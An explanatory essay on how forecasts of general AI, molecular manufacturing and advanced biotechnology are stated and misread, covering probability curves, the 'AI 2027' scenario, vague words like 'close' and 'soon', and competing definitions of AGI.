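# Timelines for Nanotechnology, General AI and Advanced Biotechnology, and What "Close" Means in Them

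## What a timeline forecast contains

A technology timeline is a forecast of when a specified technology will exist. People have made such forecasts for molecular manufacturing, general AI and advanced biotechnology, and those who follow these fields often say that one or another is close.

Molecular manufacturing, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology, means building products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Nanotechnology also includes products already on sale, such as fine powders and coatings. General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though no definition is universally accepted. Advanced biotechnology is the loosest of these terms. It includes cures for most disease and, further in the future, radical life extension, meaning medicine that would lengthen human life far beyond today's limits.

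Published dates for general AI alone range from "already here" to "centuries away". The rows below come from three sources. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, collects other people's forecasts and adds Ord's own. Lee's Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) ("Will Anyone Be Able to Score the Forecast 'AGI 2027'?") compares three groups of forecasters. The oldest row comes from *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

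| Date given | Forecaster | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already here | An article in *Nature*, February 2026 | Today's best AI counts as AGI | Forethought |
| 2027 | Nathan Benaich, investor, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | Lee |
| 2030 (50% likely by then) | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Forethought |
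| 2038 (50% likely by then) | Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Forethought |
| 2050 (panel median) | LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters, June 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Lee |
| More than 175 years (a 1 in 5 chance) | Ege Erdil, 2023 | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | *AI Timelines* |

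Erdil is not alone in forecasting a long wait, since the economist Robin Hanson once calculated one of centuries. But the six people in the first column did not all answer the same question. Ord finds it debatable whether today's systems already count as AGI, yet he puts the more drastic event in the fourth row twelve years off. The choice of event can move a date by decades even when the same people are answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

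### Milestone, date, probability, conditions

A complete forecast states a milestone, a date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by that date, and the conditions under which the forecast holds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) included all four. Its milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

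The condition is the part of a forecast that people most often drop. Suppose governments pause AI development in 2027 and no Automated Coder appears before 2031. Kokotajlo would look badly wrong to anyone who ignored the condition, but his forecast would not have been tested. Forecasts in the other two fields can need conditions just as much, because a date for a molecular factory may assume that somebody funds the research, and a date for a cure may assume that advanced AI arrives first.

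"AGI is close" lacks all four parts of a timeline forecast: an event that two people would recognise on the same day, a year, odds and assumptions. Someone who expects human-level AI next spring and someone who gives it even odds by 2045 can both agree with it.

Most public claims fall in between. Benaich's annual State of AI Report closes its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027", which gives only a year, and Lee reasonably asks how anyone will grade it twelve months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in early 2025. In remarks that Ord quotes, he expected AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. That gives two dates with rough probabilities, but "possibly" might mean 10% or 50%, and he still describes the event with a metaphor.

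Someone can fill in a forecast's missing parts later. The safety group Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, then gives it a probability of about 6%. The probability would have been higher under a weaker definition of "powerful AI".

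A forecast also needs to include the date it was made, because forecasters revise their predictions quickly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) followed a group of well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates each. Several had moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.

### Three numbers from one curve

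Probability is the hardest part to convey, because a careful forecaster considers a range of dates possible. For the milestone in the table's third row, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AI early, drew a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over future years. Ord reports the curve's main features as of early 2026.

The mode is the most likely year, which was 2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after, and Kokotajlo's was 2030. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, and Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

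The peak comes before the median because the curve is lopsided. It cannot extend into the past, since the AI does not exist yet, but it can have a long tail into the future. Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by the end of 2028, and at least 10 percentage points of that fell before 2028 began, so 2028, the "most likely year", had at most about a 17% chance.

Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential terms, which makes it easier to picture.

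| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A reader who hears only the number 2028 will take it for the date Kokotajlo expects, and if no such AI exists by the start of 2029, will conclude that Kokotajlo was wrong. But on Kokotajlo's own figures, there was a 73% chance that there would be no such AI by then.

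The median is somewhat better. Still, Ord thinks that almost anyone who hears "4 years" will understand "between 3 and 5 years". Counting from early 2026, that window falls entirely within the next presidential term, which has a 35% probability as a whole. The window's probability is therefore below 35%, leaving about a two-in-three chance that the event comes earlier or later than the reader expects. People also often take the median as the date by which the event will *probably* have happened, when there is only a 50% chance that it will have.

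Kokotajlo put 63% of the probability before January 2033, but a reader who saw only the interval, 2027 to after 2050, and spread belief evenly across it would put about 30% there. The ends of the interval are also not outer limits, since Kokotajlo allowed one chance in five that the true date falls outside them. Ord imagines a policymaker who looks at the whole curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord accepts this as a better summary than "4 years", while granting that it understates the information in the curve. Ord also warns that a minister who hears that the experts don't know may feel free to pick whichever date is convenient, and compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

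Ord's curve has the same general shape, stretched to the right. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years (roughly 2029 to 2126). Ord could sound like an alarmist or a confirmed sceptic depending on which end of that interval is quoted. Ord also gives about a one-in-five chance to the next five years, which the median alone, a dozen years away, would not show.

Ord's median of 2038 is eight years later than Kokotajlo's 2030, but the two forecasts are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's system need only match top experts at their work, while Ord's must already be doubling the pace of science and technology. Both expect Kokotajlo's milestone to come first, so part of the eight-year gap could be the time between the two events. Some of the gap is probably disagreement, but readers can't work out how much from the medians alone.

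Kokotajlo's curve serves here as an example and is no longer current. In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the probability of reaching it before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author and assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). On the early-2026 curve, that probability was between 10% and 27%.

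### Can "a few years" and "10 to 20 years" be the same forecast?

Ord claims that much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. A person worried about AI risk says that AI could transform the world within a few years. They need not think this probable, because even a 10% or 20% chance matters when so much is at stake. A more conservative person replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few, which compares the probabilities without weighing the stakes. Both statements can be true at once, and Ord says that both are true on his own distribution.

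"A few years" and "10 to 20 years" are not both true on Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026. It put 27% on arrival by the end of 2028, which is a fair reading of "a few years". In the terms table, everything after January 2037 came to 24%, and more than 10% of that lay beyond 2050, which leaves less than 14% for 2037 to 2050. Adding 2036 would bring only a few points more, so "10 to 20 years" would still fall well short of 27%. Someone who thinks 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few therefore disagrees with Kokotajlo about the world. Careful phrasing can't remove that disagreement, so Ord's point resolves only some disputes.

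The 2023 debate is a cleaner test, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were answering the same question on the same occasion. They were asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Ord stresses how much their three curves overlap, and the *AI Timelines* discussion partly supports this. Cotra gave a 25% chance by about the date for which Kokotajlo gave 50%. To move from 25% to 50%, a person needs evidence only three times as probable if AI reaches that capability by that date as if it doesn't. Cotra remarked on how hard it is to argue over a difference so small, but it can produce a nine-year gap between two medians.

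The gap with Erdil is much larger. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that general AI is more than 75 years away, for reasons to do with how AI develops. Kokotajlo and Cotra both relied on models that estimate how much computing power general AI needs and when companies will have it. Erdil gave those models a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters, and said that anyone who fully accepted them would end up near Cotra's answer. Erdil gave the other 50% to worlds where the models are wrong in important ways and nobody has another clear route to general AI. If general AI has almost no chance of arriving in the first 13 years in those worlds, the overall chance of arrival by Cotra's median date drops from 50% to about 25%, and the overall median moves decades later.

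Kokotajlo and Erdil also allowed for unforeseen problems differently. Kokotajlo added about three years to a forecast, while Erdil multiplied the whole predicted wait by some factor. The choice of method hardly affects a short forecast but greatly changes a long one.

Later evidence bears on some of this, which is a good sign that the dispute was about more than words. In Erdil's 2023 median scenario, a single AI lab might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, less than three years later, at an annual rate of $47 billion. By early 2026, Erdil's median for full automation of remote work had moved from the 2060s to 2045, while Kokotajlo's had moved from 2027 to 2030. The revenue figure is evidence against a slow commercial path, though it can't directly settle anything about AGI.

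Even close colleagues can agree about the early part of a forecast and disagree about the rest. These are the full August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder from Lifland and colleagues, who all used the same model, milestone and condition.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
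| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three give much the same answer on whether it could come within a year, but the dates by which they are 90% sure it will have come span forty years. Sarma and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. They conclude that differing definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

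### How "AI 2027" became a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a dated story that starts with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches superhuman AI in 2027. Many readers and much of the press took the 2027 date as a prediction.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when work on the first draft began in January 2024. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because, as co-author Scott Alexander admitted at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, changing it would have been annoying. Alexander told readers to think of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster.

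The qualification was public from the start, but not where most people looked. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, said that visitors to the website mainly read the story, while the numerical forecasts are a click away in the appendices. The opening page calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". It also describes the story as one of many possible futures, but few readers are likely to give that sentence as much weight as the year in the title. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later.

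When the group published longer timelines that winter, newspapers reported that it had backed down. *The Guardian* said in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's team objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) that they had never been confident of 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. The forecast had moved later, but this comparison overstated the change. It put the change at about three and a half years, from 2027 (taken as the middle of the year) to Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030. The median had moved by two and a half years, and the most likely year by one, from 2027 to 2028.

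Ord attributes the confusion to the many outlets that reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction, and expects people to hold it against the authors once 2027 has passed. Ord observes that academics may hope readers treat a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining. This account is fair to the authors' statistics, but it rather understates how much their choice of title contributed to the confusion.

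By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had returned to forecasting 2027. After seeing evidence that AI was speeding up AI research far more than they had expected, they all judged that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive that year if nobody deliberately slowed things down. They published this under the heading "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and gave the odds and the condition further down the page.

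## What people mean by "close" and "soon"

Two people can both accept Ord's median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and still disagree about whether such AI is close. They disagree only about how short a wait must be to count as close, and the meaning of the word doesn't settle that.

Linguists class "close" with "tall" and "expensive" as a gradable adjective, one that applies in degrees. *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, by the linguist Christopher Kennedy, reviews several theories of how such words work. In one, people judge a thing against a comparison class, a set of things supplied by the context. Someone 1.75 metres tall may or may not count as tall among American men. But if the same person stands in a police line-up beside someone 1.5 metres tall, a witness can easily pick out "the tall one".

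Whether a wait seems long also depends on the timescale a person has in mind. A phone maker working on next year's model can ignore anything ten years off, but a historian thinking of the industrial revolution would consider a change of that size very close if it were ten years away.

"Close" has borderline cases even when everyone has the same comparison class in mind. If AGI ten years away is close, then AGI ten years and a day away is surely close too, because nobody would draw the line at a single day. But repeating that step about 36,500 times makes AGI "close" at 110 years. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and one of Kennedy's examples is being near the ocean. As a result, no critic can name the day on which the forecast "AGI is close", made in 2026, will turn out to have been false.

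"Closer" is much less ambiguous than "close". A person who expects AGI in 2035 and molecular factories in 2060 thinks AGI is closer, whether or not either counts as close. "Close compared with" is more likely to mislead. Kennedy points out that "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong if Kim is only five millimetres taller, and that it also suggests Kim isn't really tall. Similarly, saying that AGI is close compared with molecular manufacturing may leave listeners thinking that AGI is a long way off.

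Kennedy is also less sure that comparatives are precise for words such as "clever", which combine several qualities. This matters for AI because people use "close to AGI" to describe ability as well as time. A laboratory may be close in ability, with systems that can do most of what people can do, and still face a long wait if the last few abilities are the hard ones.

### How long is "soon"?

Few researchers have measured how much time such words cover. An early attempt, on Dutch, was van Jaarsveld and Schreuder's *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (1985). In two experiments, they gave people sentences about everyday acts with words like "soon", "recent" and "just", and asked them to estimate the time in numbers. They varied how often people do the act and how long it takes. Estimates were longer for rare acts and for lengthy ones, so "John has just married" allows a longer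 gap than "John has just smoked a cigarette".

Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024) took up the idea in English in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*. They ran five surveys, each with 100 native speakers and each about a different event in the life of an imaginary man named Tom. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, then rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. They used a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Each participant gave seven ratings for each of four expressions, all of which concern the past, so the surveys did not cover "soon".

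| Event | Times tested for "just" and "recently" | Times tested for "some time ago" and "long time ago" |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 5 minutes to 1 day | 1 hour to 3 days |
| Birthday | 1 day to 3 months | 1 week to 11 months and 3 weeks |
| Vacation | 1 day to 4 months | 4 days to 1 year |
| Year abroad, marriage | 4 days to 1 year | 1 month to 8 years |

People gave both "just" and "recently" the top rating for a marriage four days earlier. As the time grew, ratings for "just" fell faster than ratings for "recently". For all four expressions, the ratings changed fastest for brushing teeth, then for birthdays, vacations and years abroad, and slowest for marriages. The curves had much the same shape for every event and differed mainly in how far they stretched over time. Some of the stretching may come from the design, since the researchers chose the times for each event from their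 own experience, and people who rated marriages saw much longer times than people who rated toothbrushing.

People used the words for longer waits before marriage than before a year abroad, even though the researchers ranked a year abroad as both the longest and the rarest event. Something besides length and rarity seems to affect how people use them, perhaps the event's importance or how long its effects last.

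If the same holds for the future, people will probably use "soon" to cover very long periods when they talk about general AI or a cure for ageing, which would each happen once and change nearly everything afterwards. This is an extrapolation, because both teams asked only about ordinary acts and events, not technologies.

"Soon" is also relative to the day someone says it. A person who said in 2016 that AGI was coming soon, and says so again in 2026, has made two different forecasts in the same words, and the second doesn't make the first any more accurate. A speaker who keeps repeating the forecast can always seem about to be right, even as the earlier forecasts fail.

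In a third experiment, published in 2018, Jing Hu and Sam Maglio of the University of Toronto asked people when some future activity of their own would take place and how far away it felt. People in an abstract frame of mind gave later answers in days or weeks than people thinking concretely about details, yet they felt the activity was nearer. Neuroscience News describes the results in *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner*.

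Hu and Maglio's follow-up studies suggest that this happens because abstract thinkers have a wider span of time in mind and judge their estimate against it. Three months can seem short to someone thinking about the whole coming year, while two months can seem long to someone thinking only about the coming quarter.

The activities were personal plans, so applying this to technologies decades away is again a guess. But it would explain why, in debates about AI, a philosopher thinking about the future of humanity can sound more urgent than an engineer who gives an earlier date. At the least, how near forecasters make an event sound is not a reliable way to rank their dates.

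### "Short" timelines used to be longer

In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines changed in AI. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because preparation could take decades. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence that such AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and that attention should go to the problems of existing systems.

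Short timelines needed a lot of defending at that time. Toner recalls a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In 2020 Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, gave a talk on whether human-level AI "soon" was extremely unlikely. Unlike most speakers, Bergal defined these phrases with numbers, using "soon" to mean within 20 years and "extremely unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%.

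In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that a short timeline now means something like Amodei's near-certainty of genius-level AI within five years. Many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. Ord also reproduces a graph from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which shows that over five years the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

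Much of this is because people changed their minds, but some of it is only because time passed. A forecaster who has always expected human-level AI in 2035 had a short timeline by the standards of 2015, when that was twenty years away, and a long one by the standards of 2025, when it was ten years away. Someone who followed only the labels would think the forecaster had changed their mind.

Toner argues that people should find even the long camp's dates jarring. This seems right by the standards of the old debate. The argument for starting early was that 10 or 20 years might be barely enough time to prepare, and someone who now calls 15 years "long" has accepted the date that argument relied on. They may still reject the argument, for instance because they think nothing useful can be done yet, but they need to give a reason like that rather than just call the timeline long.

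A commenter on the essay objected that timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knows in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that people in tech might not know physics either.

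The story limits Toner's claim to one community without refuting it, and it shows how the reaction to a forecast depends on the comparison class. Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work would have sounded wild in that room, but it made Erdil a leading sceptic among AI forecasters.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AGI was still about a decade away. *Fortune* treated this as bad news for the industry, reporting that he had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" with a "sobering assessment" of progress (Roytburg, 2025).

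But Karpathy's decade, counted from October 2025, ends in 2035, in the middle of the period that Toner had called jarring six months earlier. It is also half of the 20 years that Bergal called "soon". A reader in 2015 would have considered Karpathy an alarmist.

In a post after the interview, Karpathy called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than the ones he met at AI house parties and on Twitter. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, invited readers to work out what this implies, and remarked that the parties must be crazy. If Karpathy's ten years is 5 to 10 times longer than these people's timelines, they would expect AGI in one or two years. Ten years is a pessimistic estimate by comparison.

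Part of the surprise also came from the industry's slogan that 2025 was "the year of agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Karpathy answered that it would more likely take a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had accepted the slogan only the day before, but then noticed that Karpathy meant something more demanding, an agent that a company could take on much as it hires an employee or an intern. The slogan and Karpathy's estimate could both be right, since useful agents could arrive in 2025 and dependable artificial employees in 2035.

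A wait can sound very short when the threshold is lower than Karpathy's. In a 2023 interview quoted in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei said that a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation "could be not very far away at all". He then explained that he meant two or three years. Few people could have guessed from the phrase alone whether he meant three years or fifteen.

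### "Remote" and "serious" possibilities

People are no more precise about probability than about time. Early in 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached America, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, because it might lead to a bomb. As Szilard remembered it, Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi explained that there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that a 10% chance of dying isn't remote, and that he would be alarmed to hear that figure from a doctor treating him for pneumonia.

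Nobody in the room disputed the number Fermi gave, but Rabi objected to the word, which implied a judgement about what to do. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to him it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The answer came on 3 March, when Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon.

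Sherman Kent, who helped write intelligence estimates for the American government, found that even the people who write such a word can disagree about what it means. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he describes an estimate from March 1951 that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

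Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had argued over the draft and settled on a phrase, believing that they agreed. Kent and a colleague found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because this estimate was the office's twenty-ninth and the earlier ones might have had the same flaw.

They drew up a chart to define what each phrase meant. The first version matched eleven phrases to eleven levels of probability, but they dropped it because the evidence never justified such fine distinctions. The second had five levels between certainty and impossibility.

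| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was forcing a bogus precision on language. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey suggesting that the problem was real but varied by expression. Intelligence readers largely agreed about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed a great deal about other expressions.

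Fermi's 10% falls in the bottom row of Kent's chart, "almost certainly not", as does the 10% chance that Kokotajlo gave in August 2026 to an Automated Coder by January 2027. Rabi could have learned from the chart what Fermi meant, but the phrase "almost certainly not" would hardly have made him take the danger more seriously. Kent warned readers that the phrase still left an appreciable chance. It is safer to state a small probability of something enormous as a number than to use any of the chart's phrases.

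A sentence like "there is a serious possibility of AGI soon" is vague about both probability and time. Given the range of probabilities that members of Kent's board assigned to "serious possibility", and the old and new meanings of a short timeline, it could mean anything from a 20% chance within twenty years to an 80% chance within five.

### "Near-term" and "long-term" AI

Researchers who study the social effects of AI often sort issues into "near-term" and "long-term", but these terms cover more than time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found that they mix four things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain they are and how extreme they are. One author they cite, Miles Brundage, defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term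 issues by ability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

The labels are convenient because the four often go together, but they don't have to. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of unfair algorithms already in use, which might entrench inequality for generations. Because the technology is current but its effects are long-term, researchers in either camp may overlook the problem. The reverse case is easier to imagine now than it was in 2020. An AI that can replace a company's whole research staff is a long-term issue by Brundage's definition, and Lifland and colleagues expect such an AI next year.

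The labels have also led people to talk past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Bostrom and Etzioni really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet, which a survey of dates could not have settled.

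Andrew Ng compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reason Ng gave was that nobody can work productively on that problem before setting foot on the planet. His comparison, too, is about whether useful work is possible yet, although it sounds like a claim about distance.

Prunkl and Whittlestone would keep the terms, but they advise writers to say which of the four they mean and to treat each as a matter of degree. An easy way to keep the terms is to give each one a length, as Treder (2008) does in *Underrating the Mid-Range*, an essay on the dangers of new technologies, particularly molecular manufacturing. He defines the short term as 1 to 5 years, the middle range as 5 to 20, and the long term as 50 to 100.

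Treder's scheme has no name for the period 20 to 50 years away, where many forecasts for all three technologies fall, and its boundaries are arbitrary. But the essay is dated October 2008, so its "mid-range" runs from 2013 to 2028. Treder expected those years to decide whether the century would bring abundance or disaster, and urged governments and companies to study how molecular manufacturing might affect them in that period. Readers can dispute or check the prediction about those years without having to guess what "mid-range" means.

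### When a vague word is the honest one

Despite his impatience with the poets, Kent deliberately kept one vague word, "possible". He advised analysts to use it when they know an event is neither certain nor impossible but have no evidence for any odds, and to leave off modifiers such as "distinctly" or "barely". If the matter is important, the word alone alerts the reader to plan for it. He added that this works only if writers use the word sparingly, because readers stop noticing it when it appears in every paragraph.

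The same defence applies to some talk of AGI being close. A false date can do more harm than honest vagueness, and someone who thinks preparations are late may have good reason to say so before they can give a year. Hu and Maglio's experiments suggest that calling AGI close could work, since people who feel that an event is near may act on it earlier, regardless of its date.

Some writers also defend vagueness about the event. Toner prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" partly because it sounds vaguer, which prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to rope up inside the cloud, although there is no exact step at which they enter it. The concept of AGI is similarly useful from a distance but much less so at the edge, where Ord thinks AI may already be.

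In the Forethought discussion, a reader of Ord's essay objected that his milestones, such as AI that could take over from humanity, are so vague that people may argue for years over whether they have been reached. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no sharp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for making AI safe. A measurable milestone, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, would make forecasters guess about the last 1%, which might stay human for legal or personal reasons. They would also still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline.

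This is a fair defence of describing the event vaguely, but a much weaker defence of giving a vague date. Unlike Kent's analyst, most people who say that AGI is close have at least rough odds in mind, and the listener can't tell from "close" what those odds are.

Another reader asked Ord what to tell friends who have no patience for probability curves, since "it could well be between 2030 and 2040" had struck them as uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is short enough for a conversation and gives two dates, but "probably" can mean quite different odds. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, the chance already reaches 76% by January 2037, which is "probable" on Kent's chart. On Ord's own curve, which has a median of 2038, the chance by 2040 is only a little better than even.

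## Which event counts as general AI

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg, a co-founder of the company who helped to popularise the term "AGI", says he often meets people whose dates for it are far from his own. When he asks them about it, he tends to find that they define AGI differently, and in some cases he agrees with them about what is going to happen.

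Legg thinks this may be partly his own fault. He suggested the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book on the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine that nobody had defined. A few years later, Legg and his colleagues learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase, with a definition, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security.

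### The definitions side by side

The table compares eight milestones. The LEAP panel's wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and that of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote the *Nature* article, and Erika Johnson, writing for the university, sets out their argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two of the milestones, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

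| Milestone | Range of tasks | Level required | Limit on cost | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Chen and colleagues, *Nature*) | Many fields, from mathematics to practical reasoning, but not every task | Flexible competence like an individual person's | None | No |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | All the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | A typical person | None | No |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten areas of cognition, including memory, vision and hearing | A well-educated adult | None | No |
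| AGI (Hassabis) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Human level, up to Einstein's on his proposed test | None | No |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Software engineering at an AI company | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work | None | No |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | No |
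| TED-AI, or Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | As good as top human experts | None | No |
| Replacement AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost all tasks | Better than people | Cheaper than people | Yes |

Of these definitions, only Replacement AI includes physical work, so a machine could meet all the others without being able to change a tyre. Chen's group defend leaving out physical ability by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. That is a good argument about intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when machines will replace nurses and plumbers. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page that tracks progress as a percentage, does include the ability to act on the physical world in AGI.

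Minimal AGI and the Automated Coder could arrive years apart, in either order. An AI that does everything people typically can might be of no use to a software company, because most people can't program. And an AI could replace every programmer at that company while still failing one of Legg's examples, counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

LEAP's definition is among the hardest to meet. The AI must beat strong professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one is enough to postpone AGI. The AI must also be on sale, and it doesn't count if it does the work at six times the cost of a person. The panelists were also forecasting the year when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, which could be well after someone builds it. A footnote in the Institute's summary gives a different standard, AI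 that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Top performers are harder to beat than people at the 90th percentile, so even this careful survey describes AGI in two different ways.

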